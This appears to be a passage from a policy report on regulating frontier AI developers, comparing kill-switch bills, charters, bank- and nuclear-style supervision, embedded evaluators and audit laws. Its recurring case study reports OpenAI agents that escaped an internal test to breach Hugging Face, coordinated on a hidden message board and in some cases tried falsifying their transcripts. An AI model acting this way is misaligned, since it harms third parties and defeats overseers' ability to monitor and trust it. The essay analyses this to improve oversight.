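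The bill applies only to certain systems, companies and incidents, and the July breach does not fit them well.

| Test in the bill | The July breach | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The system's development used computing worth over $100 million | Probably true of both models | Probably |
| The company offers "such technology" to others | OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model | Yes, if other products count |
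| It earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year | OpenAI earned far more, but nothing from the research model | Yes, if other products count |
| The incident happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" | It began in an internal hacking test | Apparently not |
| The incident is of a listed kind, such as loss of control or concealment from a monitor | Agents pursued a goal that OpenAI did not intend, and some tried falsifying their transcripts | Possibly |

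Whether OpenAI meets the law's tests for a company depends on what "such technology" means. If it means any AI system above the $100 million threshold, the law covers OpenAI because of its public products. If it means the particular system in the incident, an unreleased model is never covered, and a new model is not covered in the calendar year of its release because it earned nothing the year before. Congress is unlikely to have wanted that result, so the broader reading seems more likely.

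The exclusion for testing is a bigger obstacle. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concludes that the breach would fall outside the law. The department's lawyers would have one decent counterargument. The bill defines red-teaming, the deliberate search for a system's faults, as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI had plainly lost control of the environment once its agents were inside another company. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor limits to controlled environments, and the definition of a loss-of-control scenario repeats the exclusion. On the most natural reading, the bill does not cover the breach, even though it damaged a third party that had no part in the test, as LawAI emphasises.

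The department could not fix this by issuing a rule. The bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year, but not the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to amend the text carefully. Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and having to report every success would discourage them from testing. Exempting only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment would avoid this problem while still requiring developers to report a breach like this one. OpenAI would then have had 15 days to report, and its public statement of 21 July would have been too late under three of the four ways of dating its knowledge set out earlier.

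The revenue test would also exempt Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024 with the declared aim of selling nothing until it had built superintelligence. The company would stay exempt from the bill for as long as it kept to that plan, however much it spent. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold could cover it.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the incoming Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the rules' scope and timing uncertain because of divided government. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend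 development and internal use as well.

### The National AI Charter

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter comes much closer to real licensing. She released it as a framework on 1 October 2026 and has not yet introduced a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), every AI company would need a public charter, renewed every ten years. Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones.

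The framework combines company licences with product approval. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Each company would have a chief safety officer who reports to its board, and its executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Having to certify might make executives ask more questions about what their staff have seen. But perjury requires a knowing falsehood. At OpenAI, the leaders responsible did not know about the agents' message board, so they could have signed honestly.

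Other conditions have more to do with economic power than with safety. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, which would presumably force Google to split. Workers and the public would get seats on boards. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, supports the framework, arguing that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators already have to meet public terms before they do business. That is a fair argument for some kind of licence, but it doesn't justify all of the framework's conditions.

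The framework does not define "AI company", so a $1 billion threshold might cover a business that sells a chatbot built on another company's model. Congress would then have to vote on that business as well as on OpenAI. Voting on individual companies would give elected members a direct say, but it would mean abandoning Weber's principle of regulating by general rule.

American banking history suggests some caution about this. Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States for 20 years in 1816, and renewing the charter became a fight over President Andrew Jackson's re-election. The bank lent money to politicians and paid for campaign material. Jackson vetoed the new charter in 1832, and the bank lost its national role. Since the 1860s a federal official, the Comptroller of the Currency, has chartered national banks under a general law. Jayapal's proposed authority would work similarly,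 but only for the smaller companies.

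## Supervising developers with permanent examination teams

The Comptroller of the Currency also sends examiners into the banks it charters, because a charter granted years ago doesn't show what a bank is doing now. Regulators call this supervision. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post by Peter Wills for the research organisation GovAI, defines it as the power to demand non-public information without opening a formal investigation, combined with discretion over how to act on that information. Supervisors can read internal documents, sit in on meetings, question employees at any level and look at a new product before it goes on sale. If something worries them, they can give informal advice, require changes, delay a launch or begin enforcement.

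A supervisor can act on a concern before any rule has been broken, while an official who only enforces rules has to wait for a breach. For example, a law requiring OpenAI to report any break-in at another company would have given officials nothing to enforce in May 2026, when OpenAI's agents had started their message board but had not yet attacked Hugging Face. A supervisor who heard about the board could have asked what it was for and told OpenAI to suspend the runs until someone found out.

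Wills would base supervision on a statute that forbids certain activities, such as training a model above a computing threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. The duty would therefore begin before there was a product. Supervisors could learn about unannounced capabilities and how the company uses its own models.

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer paper behind the post, sets three conditions for using supervision, because supervisors hold real power and sometimes face little oversight themselves:

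- No other approach to regulation can achieve the objective.
- The objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion.
- Supervision could actually achieve it.

Wills thinks frontier AI meets the conditions for supervision. Anyone who takes the risk of a very large accident seriously can easily accept the condition about importance. The claim that nothing else would work is harder to establish, since governments have hardly tried compulsory audits or strict liability on these companies. It is also uncertain whether supervision could succeed. A bank examiner who fears losses can tell the bank to hold another billion dollars of capital, and nuclear engineers have an accepted way to estimate how often an accident would damage a reactor's core. AI has no comparable measure of safety. But the lack of one also prevents anyone from writing good detailed rules, whereas supervisors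 can at least learn as they go.

### A year at a bank and a day at a reactor

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assigns a dedicated team to each of the largest banking groups. The team begins the year with a plan that lists the bank's main risks and the subjects the team will examine. It then spends most of its time reading the bank's daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, many of which the bank's own managers also use. Examiners also meet everyone from business specialists to directors, and ask how they satisfied themselves that particular decisions were sound.

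Several times a year the team examines one subject in depth, such as how the bank values its loans. It requests documents in advance, checks samples, interviews staff and sends the bank a letter listing faults and deadlines for fixing them. The Fed also runs annual stress tests, which estimate how much each big bank would lose in the same hypothetical recession. Finally, the team gives the bank a rating, which the bank must keep secret, and reports to the bank's board.

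Bank examiners mostly judge how well a bank controls its risks, and look at individual transactions only to check those controls. Examiners at an AI developer would similarly examine how the company monitors its agents, and would repeat a safety test when the result looked surprising.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at each site with a working reactor. They visit the control room, read the logs, attend the plant's daily meetings and watch maintenance. Federal rules require the owner to give them free office space and the same immediate access as a regular employee. The rules also forbid staff from warning colleagues that an inspector is coming. Workers can raise concerns with the inspectors privately, and the law protects those who do from retaliation.

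An on-site office matters more at a reactor, where an inspector may notice a leak, than at a company whose work is mostly on computers. British bank supervisors generally work without one. The right to search logs would be more useful to an AI supervisor than an office at the developer.

Inspectors on site can also miss problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. NRC inspectors had worked at the plant for years. Officials at headquarters had suspected cracks there but let the plant run nearly seven weeks past the date they had proposed for an inspection. The NRC's inspector general concluded that they did this largely to spare the owner expense.

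### From a question to the loss of a licence

Supervisors have a ladder of measures. The table shows the main steps in American banking, with a possible version for AI.

| Step | At a bank | At a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Examiners ask managers to explain a decision | Why did staff let a run continue after an alert? |
| Finding | A letter sets a deadline for repairs | Repair the monitoring tool within 30 days |
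| Urgent finding | The bank must act immediately | Repair it before the next run |
| Private agreement | The board signs a plan | The board agrees new limits on internal agents |
| Public order or fine | The bank must change a practice or pay | The same |
| Restriction | The Fed capped Wells Fargo's size from 2018 to 2025 | No training runs above a set size |
| Loss of licence | The authorities close the bank | No frontier development at all |

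Ian Ayres, an American legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, explained in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) why the lower steps depend on the top one. They drew the measures as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base because regulators should use it most. Persuasion works when a company expects a harsher measure if it refuses. Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise write that a warning has little force if the recipient knows that an order will never follow. A regulator with a credible final sanction can therefore be friendly most of the time. It also needs the steps in between, because companies know that a regulator whose only penalty is closure won't use it for a moderate fault.

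Suppose a company refuses to give way, and at each step the supervisor moves up to the next with probability *q*. After *k* moves, the chance that it has reached the top is

*q*^*k*

Going from a question to the loss of a licence takes six moves up the table. A supervisor who makes each move nine times in ten has about a 53% chance of reaching the last step, compared with less than 2% for one who makes it half the time. A company that can estimate this rate, *q*, from past cases will take the first supervisor's letters much more seriously.

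If each step of escalation took two months, the supervisor would need a year to reach the last one. At one doubling every four months, the length of tasks that models can complete would double three times in that year. A supervisor of AI developers would therefore need shorter deadlines than a bank supervisor, and permission to skip steps in an emergency.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

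Two banks failed in March 2023 even though their supervisors had long known that they were badly run. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, had tripled its assets from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Fed examiners send six findings on how the bank would cope if it ran short of cash |
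| May 2022 | They send three urgent findings on its board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | They downgrade its governance and begin to draft a private agreement |
| November 2022 | They send a finding on how it models the risk of rising interest rates |
| 9 March 2023 | Depositors withdraw $42 billion in a day |
| 10 March 2023 | California's regulator closes the bank |

The private agreement was still a draft when the bank failed, and examiners had spent 16 months using only their milder supervisory measures. The bank had 31 unresolved findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Fed's own review, led by its vice-chair, Michael Barr. The review concluded that examiners had not grasped how serious the problems were as the bank grew, and had not done enough to get the known ones fixed quickly. Barr also blamed the Fed's leadership for encouraging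 less assertive supervision in earlier years. His predecessor, Randal Quarles, disputed this.

Switzerland's supervisor, FINMA, was much more active at Credit Suisse, carrying out 108 on-site reviews from 2018 to 2022. These produced 382 demands for action, 113 of them on matters it rated high or critical risk. FINMA had also completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank over the years. Customers began withdrawing huge sums in October 2022, and the government arranged the bank's sale to UBS over a weekend in March 2023.

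Rosenbacke and colleagues say that FINMA had broad powers but never used the strongest one. That is true, but revoking the licence of a bank as large as Credit Suisse could have caused the panic FINMA wanted to prevent. FINMA also lacked a useful intermediate penalty because Swiss law did not let it fine banks. It asked for that power afterwards. A parliamentary inquiry in 2024 put most of the blame on the bank's managers, but also criticised FINMA for relaxing the bank's capital requirements in 2017.

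A government that relied on a developer's models for defence or public services might be just as reluctant to take away the developer's licence. An order to stop one training run would be a more believable threat, because the developer could keep serving its customers.

These cases make supervision look worse than it is, because the failures that supervisors prevent don't make the news. A 2020 paper by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, economists at the New York Fed, avoids this problem by comparing similar banks that got different amounts of supervision. The amounts differ because each regional Fed focuses most on the largest banks in its district. Banks that got more supervision had safer loans and steadier earnings, without slower growth or lower profits. This is good evidence that routine supervision reduces ordinary risks, though it can't show whether supervision would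 prevent a rare disaster at an AI company.

### How many examiners it would take

In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank groups, or 120 to 160 in all. Teams of the same size would require 75 to 100 people for five frontier developers, or 90 to 120 for six. If each person cost $500,000 a year including overheads, a staff of 120 would cost $60 million a year. Banks and nuclear plants pay for their supervisors through compulsory fees, and AI developers could easily do the same.

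The Fed's teams can call on specialists, and other U.S. agencies send examiners to banks too. The Comptroller's office had around 65 people at JPMorgan in 2012, when traders there lost more than $6 billion on a portfolio that the bank had told the office very little about. So 20 people per developer is probably a minimum.

JPMorgan employed about 240,000 people in 2014, or at least 12,000 for each Fed examiner. A team of the same size at a developer with 5,000 staff would have only 250 to 330 employees per examiner. But AI agents now do much of the work to be supervised. About 1,200 agents used the message board in that one evaluation at OpenAI, or 60 to 80 for each member of such a team.

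Agents also produce far more text than examiners can read. If a person needed 20 minutes for each of the 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic searched, a team of 20 would take about a year and a half. Examiners would do better to concentrate on whether the company's own monitoring works. They could test it by planting transcripts of known misbehaviour and counting how many the monitors catch.

Recruitment will be harder than funding. Wills accepts that governments often won't match industry salaries, but hopes that public service and real authority will attract good people anyway. Britain's AI Security Institute already employs about as many technical staff as this plan needs, which suggests the hope is realistic for at least one government.

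### The embedded evaluators

Developers have started to admit outsiders voluntarily. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised third-party evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's and pointed to bank supervision as a model. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise that day.

Permanent examination teams would be a large change from earlier practice. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published.

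Anthropic has gone further in keeping the promise. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may dispute a redaction in public without revealing the redacted material.

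Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, has the lowest of three levels of access and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but says the terms fall short of Altman's promise:

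- Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of how well its models behave after training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
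- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

The restrictions on talking to staff are the most worrying part. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal messages. An employee who saw something like the message board would have no private way to tell these assessors, whereas a nuclear worker can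 knock on the inspector's door.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence from the reports, but it can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the access over time. It may do so, but three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. Dismissed employees may hold a grudge, but the published terms largely support their concern.

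Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that bank supervision works because supervisors have three things that embedded evaluators lack. One is pay that the supervised company can't cut off. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. But it directly pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to commercial ties of this kind. Anthropic has discussed having nonprofits use their own money, which would reduce the conflict of interest but leave oversight dependent on donors. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Few government inspectors face offers of that kind. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all participating developers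 pay into a common fund controlled by an independent body.

They also want a written escalation path from a named senior manager to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. METR's right to dispute redactions and Apollo's right to report a refusal are useful, but they only let the two organizations inform the public, which can complain but can't order the company to do anything.

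The biggest gap is the lack of power to stop work. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give someone whom the chief executive doesn't control authority over three actions: starting a training run above a computing threshold, releasing a model above a capability threshold, and letting agents operate outside an isolated environment. The terms OpenAI announced in November concern access and publication, so they don't provide this authority.

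A contract could give examiners the power to order a stop before any law did. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the New York banks' clearing house, which examined its own members in the nineteenth century and could suspend or expel them. But banks needed the clearing house to do business, whereas developers can operate without METR. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract, so they think the arrangement would eventually need a statute. ARI, a US advocacy group, has proposed one under which government officials would examine developers and could issue emergency orders, subject to prompt court review.

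Access without power still has some value. METR could not have estimated Anthropic's speed-up without working inside the company. In a lawsuit against OpenAI filed in November, California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If the number is right, a supervisor with routine access could have asked about the earlier incidents as they happened.

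### What can go wrong with supervisors

Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer gradually comes to serve the companies it oversees. An examiner may go easy on a company in the hope of getting a job there, or may spend so long with its staff that they start to share the same assumptions. Supervision is especially prone to capture because examiners decide what to pursue and do much of their work in secret. The high salaries at AI developers increase the temptation to go easy on them in the hope of a job.

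Wills's paper lists remedies that bank supervisors have used or considered, including moving examiners to another company at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining a company they examined, and having more than one agency examine each company. The NRC similarly limits resident inspectors to seven years at one site.

The best evidence supports having a second agency examine the same developer. Many American banks with state charters alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule, so both judge the same bank. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found in 2014 that the federal examiners lowered banks' ratings nearly twice as often, and that banks did worse in states with more lenient examiners. The evidence is weaker for making regulators wait before they take private jobs. In another 2014 paper, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that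 more regulators left for such jobs when enforcement was strict, which does not fit well with the idea that they earn those jobs by being lenient. A long waiting period might also deter the few people who understand frontier models well enough to supervise them. For AI, a shorter one seems better, combined with a ban on working on a former employer's case.

Examining the same subject at several companies also helps, because an examiner who has seen four versions of a safeguard is less likely to accept a bad one as normal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows that this is feasible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in one exercise on the risks of agents used inside the companies, and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. They took part voluntarily, so the exercise provides little evidence of how a reluctant company would behave.

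Joint examinations can also reveal risks that build up at several companies at once. Bank supervisors largely missed such risks before the 2008 crisis, and their response included stress tests, which estimate how banks would fare in a hypothetical recession. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes buffers like those used in banking and shared incident reporting for frontier developers, and offers the scheme for others to criticise and pilot. The hard part would be agreeing on an AI equivalent of the hypothetical recession.

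Wide discretion creates the opposite danger, that an official treats a company harshly or inconsistently. The usual remedies are written reasons and a right of appeal. In 1994 Congress required the federal bank agencies to set up internal appeals, but the legal scholar Julie Andersen Hill found in 2015 that banks seldom used them. Perhaps most findings were fair, or perhaps banks did not want to annoy examiners who would return the next year. An AI developer would therefore need to be able to challenge serious orders in court quickly enough for a ruling to matter. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that supervisors should record decisions not to act, so that others can review them. This seems worth copying, because the worst supervisory mistakes at Silicon Valley Bank were delays, which produce no decision to appeal.

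Through mission creep, a team that a legislature created to prevent catastrophes could end up judging chatbots' political opinions. Wills would limit the mandate to the most serious risks and leave the rest to other regulators. Banking shows how a vague mandate can expand. American bank examiners used to consider "reputation risk", and critics complained that this let them press banks to drop lawful but unpopular customers. In 2025 the federal agencies told examiners to stop considering it. It is too early to say whether narrower examinations will miss real dangers, but the episode suggests that a legislature should specify in the statute what an AI supervisor may examine instead of leaving the agency to correct itself later.

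Supervisors also collect secrets that spies and criminals want. In 2025 the Comptroller's office disclosed that hackers had been reading the email of about 100 of its officials for more than a year, including sensitive information about banks' finances. JPMorgan and another large bank then cut back on what they sent it electronically, so the breach also damaged supervision. If examiners worked on the developer's premises, as METR does at Anthropic, the agency would not hold copies of the weights, but examiners' notes about the developer's weak points would still be worth stealing.

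## Relying on professionals and licensed auditors

A government that can't hire enough examiners can leave much of the checking to people outside the civil service, as the NHS left most decisions about patients to doctors. It could rely on a developer's own safety staff to refuse dangerous work, or on independent auditors to report it. Either way, officials accept judgements they mostly couldn't make themselves.

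### Why states delegate to professions

In *Professionalism: The Third Logic* (2001), the American sociologist Eliot Freidson described three ways to control work. In a market, customers decide what they will pay for. In a bureaucracy, managers decide how staff do the job. Under professionalism, the members of an occupation control their own training, judge one another's work and decide who may practise. The state protects this monopoly because customers and managers can't easily tell good work from bad. In return, it expects members to care more about doing the work well than about making money, and to refuse a client or employer who wants it done badly.

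Freidson knew how far real professions fall short of this. *Doctoring Together* (1975), his study of a large medical practice, found that doctors rarely disciplined a bad colleague and mostly just stopped referring patients to that colleague.

In *The Structuring of Organizations* (1979), the management scholar Henry Mintzberg called a hospital a "professional bureaucracy", an organisation that runs on professional judgement. No manager has to coordinate the surgeon and the anaesthetist during an operation, because each has learned in training what the other will do. This works when a job is hard enough to need long training but stable enough for the training to stay useful. For work that is hard and keeps changing, Mintzberg described the "adhocracy", in which experts form temporary teams and invent their methods as they go.

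A frontier AI developer looks much more like an adhocracy. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to trust AI researchers the way patients trust surgeons, because AI research has no real equivalent yet to the surgeon's standard procedures.

### Whether AI safety is a profession

A profession needs five things before a state can sensibly rely on it.

| Requirement | Doctors | AI safety staff and evaluators |
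|---|---|---|
| Agreed knowledge | Trials, textbooks and clinical guidelines | Published methods, but no agreement on how safe is safe enough |
| Training | Medical school and supervised practice | Many routes and no required qualification |
| A code | Enforceable standards of conduct | Company policies and voluntary codes |
| Power to exclude | A regulator can end a doctor's career | An employer can dismiss people, but a rival can hire them |
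| A duty above the employer's orders | The patient's interests come first | A right to report some dangers, but no general duty |

A legislature could create a professional code, a register and a disciplinary board within a few years, but these depend on agreed knowledge, which it can't create. An engineer who refuses to approve a bridge can point to a calculation that other engineers would accept. A safety researcher who objects to a training run may have only worrying transcripts and an opinion about them, and a manager can find another researcher who disagrees.

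AI companies and established professions differ most in practice over whether staff have a duty that overrides their employer's orders. Under the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body, an engineer who is overruled in a way that endangers life must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority. AI safety staff have had to ask for permission to do this. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked for an anonymous way to reach the company's board, regulators and independent experts, and for the freedom to go public if no such channel existed. A month earlier,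 journalists had revealed that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the condition.

California met part of the letter's demands with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers (Nolan 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). Covered employees can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. But the AI-specific protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the most serious safety risks. An engineer who came across something like the agents' message board while repairing a server might have to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law. Illinois has since required confidential reporting channels too, according to Morrison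 Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

These laws provide valuable protection for people who speak up, but they don't require anyone to do so. Employees who use a right to report to the authorities have to justify it to their colleagues, but a professional duty would shift the burden of explanation to those who stay silent. The duty would need careful limits, because a regulator that received every doubt researchers had would soon stop reading the reports.

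### The audit laws of 2026

A government can also require a company to hire an outside auditor to compare its conduct with a standard and report the result. Auditing relies less on the individual than a full profession does, because the auditor works for a different organisation and can lose a client without losing a job.

Illinois became the first American state to require large AI developers to pay for a yearly compliance audit when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July. This requirement goes further than the California and New York laws, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). DLA Piper (2026) reports that the auditor must be independent and suitably experienced, must have access to all necessary materials, and must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules.

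The weak point of these audits is the standard they apply. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the company has kept to its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer with a vague framework will pass more easily than one that made precise promises. In the Hugging Face case, an auditor could have established whether on-call staff followed OpenAI's procedure when they let the run continue after the June alert. If the procedure left the decision to them, OpenAI would have passed.

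The penalties are also small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit duty applies to developers with revenue above $500 million, and a company at that threshold takes in $3 million in a little over two days. A developer that cared only about money would ignore the law whenever a safeguard cost more than the fine, even if the state caught every violation. There is more hope that developers would comply to avoid a bad audit, which could embarrass them in front of customers, insurers and courts.

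California passed two laws about auditors in September, but neither requires frontier developers to hire one. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, and to write procedures for suspending them for reasons including conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. An auditor may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

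The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from selling audits of compliance with state law. This gives the state something like a profession's power to exclude practitioners. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors also can't negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it or punish their own staff for whistleblowing, and members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct. A stricter earlier version would have kept auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit.

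On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page accord with four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks the monitoring again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, but will meet regularly to develop standards.

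| Arrangement | Must a developer have an audit? | What happens after a failure | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yes, every year | Fines of up to $3 million for the developer | January 2028 |
| SB 813 (California) | No | The state can suspend the auditor's designation | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| AB 1405 (California) | No, but auditors must register | The state can strike the auditor off the register | January 2029 |
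| White House Accord | Only by its own promise | The board committee follows it up | No date |

These dates are late given how fast the industry moves. Illinois will require the audits 544 days after signing its law. If the length of task that models can do doubles every four months, it will double about four and a half times in that period, and about seven times in the 845 days that California's register will take. Congress could also displace the state laws before those dates.

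The four arrangements leave the required depth of an audit largely undefined. In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for compulsory audits, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to define it. At the lowest level, auditors spend a limited time on particular systems and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The institute recommended the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the next one up as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR's six days at OpenAI, with transcripts that OpenAI had selected, would probably count as the lowest level. A law that named a level would at least prevent a company from meeting an audit requirement with only a week of interviews.

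### A market for auditors

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that private regulators compete for government licences and for customers. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, such as a limit on some kind of accident, and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy regulatory services from one of them, but could choose which and could switch. The regulators would compete on cost and on better ways of checking developers, including ways that use AI.

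Under the model in Hadfield and Freedman's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, companies and private experts supply the technical knowledge that officials lack. The government makes choices about values, such as how much risk to accept, because private bodies have no mandate to make them. Only a government can set a minimum that binds everyone, decide who is liable for harm, and grant or withdraw licences. The paper cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates thousands of American brokerage firms and is supervised by a public agency.

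Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, makes the system voluntary and offers developers a reward for joining. It would work like this:

1. A legislature sets up a commission that licenses private governance bodies.
2. A developer chooses one of them, and the body certifies that the developer meets its safety and security standards.
3. While the certificate lasts, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models can't sue the developer for damages.
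4. The private body audits the developer every year and can withdraw the certificate.
5. The commission reviews the private bodies and can withdraw their licences.

A developer that behaves recklessly or deceitfully loses the protection. Ball defends the bargain by arguing that AI will become a basic technology like electricity, and that nobody sues the power company when a criminal uses electricity. He also fears that lawsuits would let randomly chosen judges and jurors set the first safety standards through unusual individual cases.

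The analogy is reasonable for everyday misuse, but a developer can train its model to refuse some requests, while a power company can't refuse to supply electricity for one particular crime. Under Ball's outline, a victim of misuse could sue only the user, who may have no money or be impossible to find. Ball complains that only about half the money from injury lawsuits reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the American compensation scheme for vaccine injuries, but his outline includes no such scheme. He does suggest softer versions, such as ending the protection when damage exceeds $500 million.

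The reward is also poorly matched to the hardest part of oversight, which is overseeing a developer's internal work. Ball deliberately keeps developers liable for what their models do inside the company, such as escaping from a test. That seems right, but it means that joining gives a developer no protection for its internal work. A certifier could still make good internal controls a condition of the certificate, and would need to, since the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test.

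Legislators have so far offered less than Ball wants. An early version of California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general appoint private certifiers, and courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In the final act, an audit is merely "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, so developers may doubt that it is worth the trouble. Hadfield and Freedman report that a bill in Ohio would create the stronger presumption found in California's early version. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would require large developers to hire licensed verifiers.

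### Whether auditors would compete on leniency

The obvious objection to a market for auditors is that developers would choose the most lenient one. Strict auditors would lose customers, which would give the others a reason to be lenient.

Ball replies that the government can withdraw a lax certifier's licence, which also ends the legal protection of every developer that used it. If two companies share a certifier and one company's poorly checked model causes a disaster, the other loses its protection too, so neither should want a certifier known to be lax. Hadfield and Freedman would let the government revoke a licence when a verifier misled it, lost its independence or fell behind the technology.

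This threat is weaker than it sounds. Suppose that an honest but critical report carries a probability *q* of losing a client whose future fees are worth *V*, and that the government catches a lenient auditor with probability *c* and takes away a licence worth *L*. An auditor that cares only about money will be honest if

*c* × *L* > *q* × *V*

Suppose each client is worth $20 million to an auditor, and an honest report has an even chance of losing that client. If the government catches one lenient audit in twenty, the auditor's licence must be worth more than $200 million to deter leniency, which takes more than ten clients of that size. The West has only about six frontier developers. An auditor with five of them as clients would have a licence worth $100 million, so the government would need to catch more than one lenient audit in ten.

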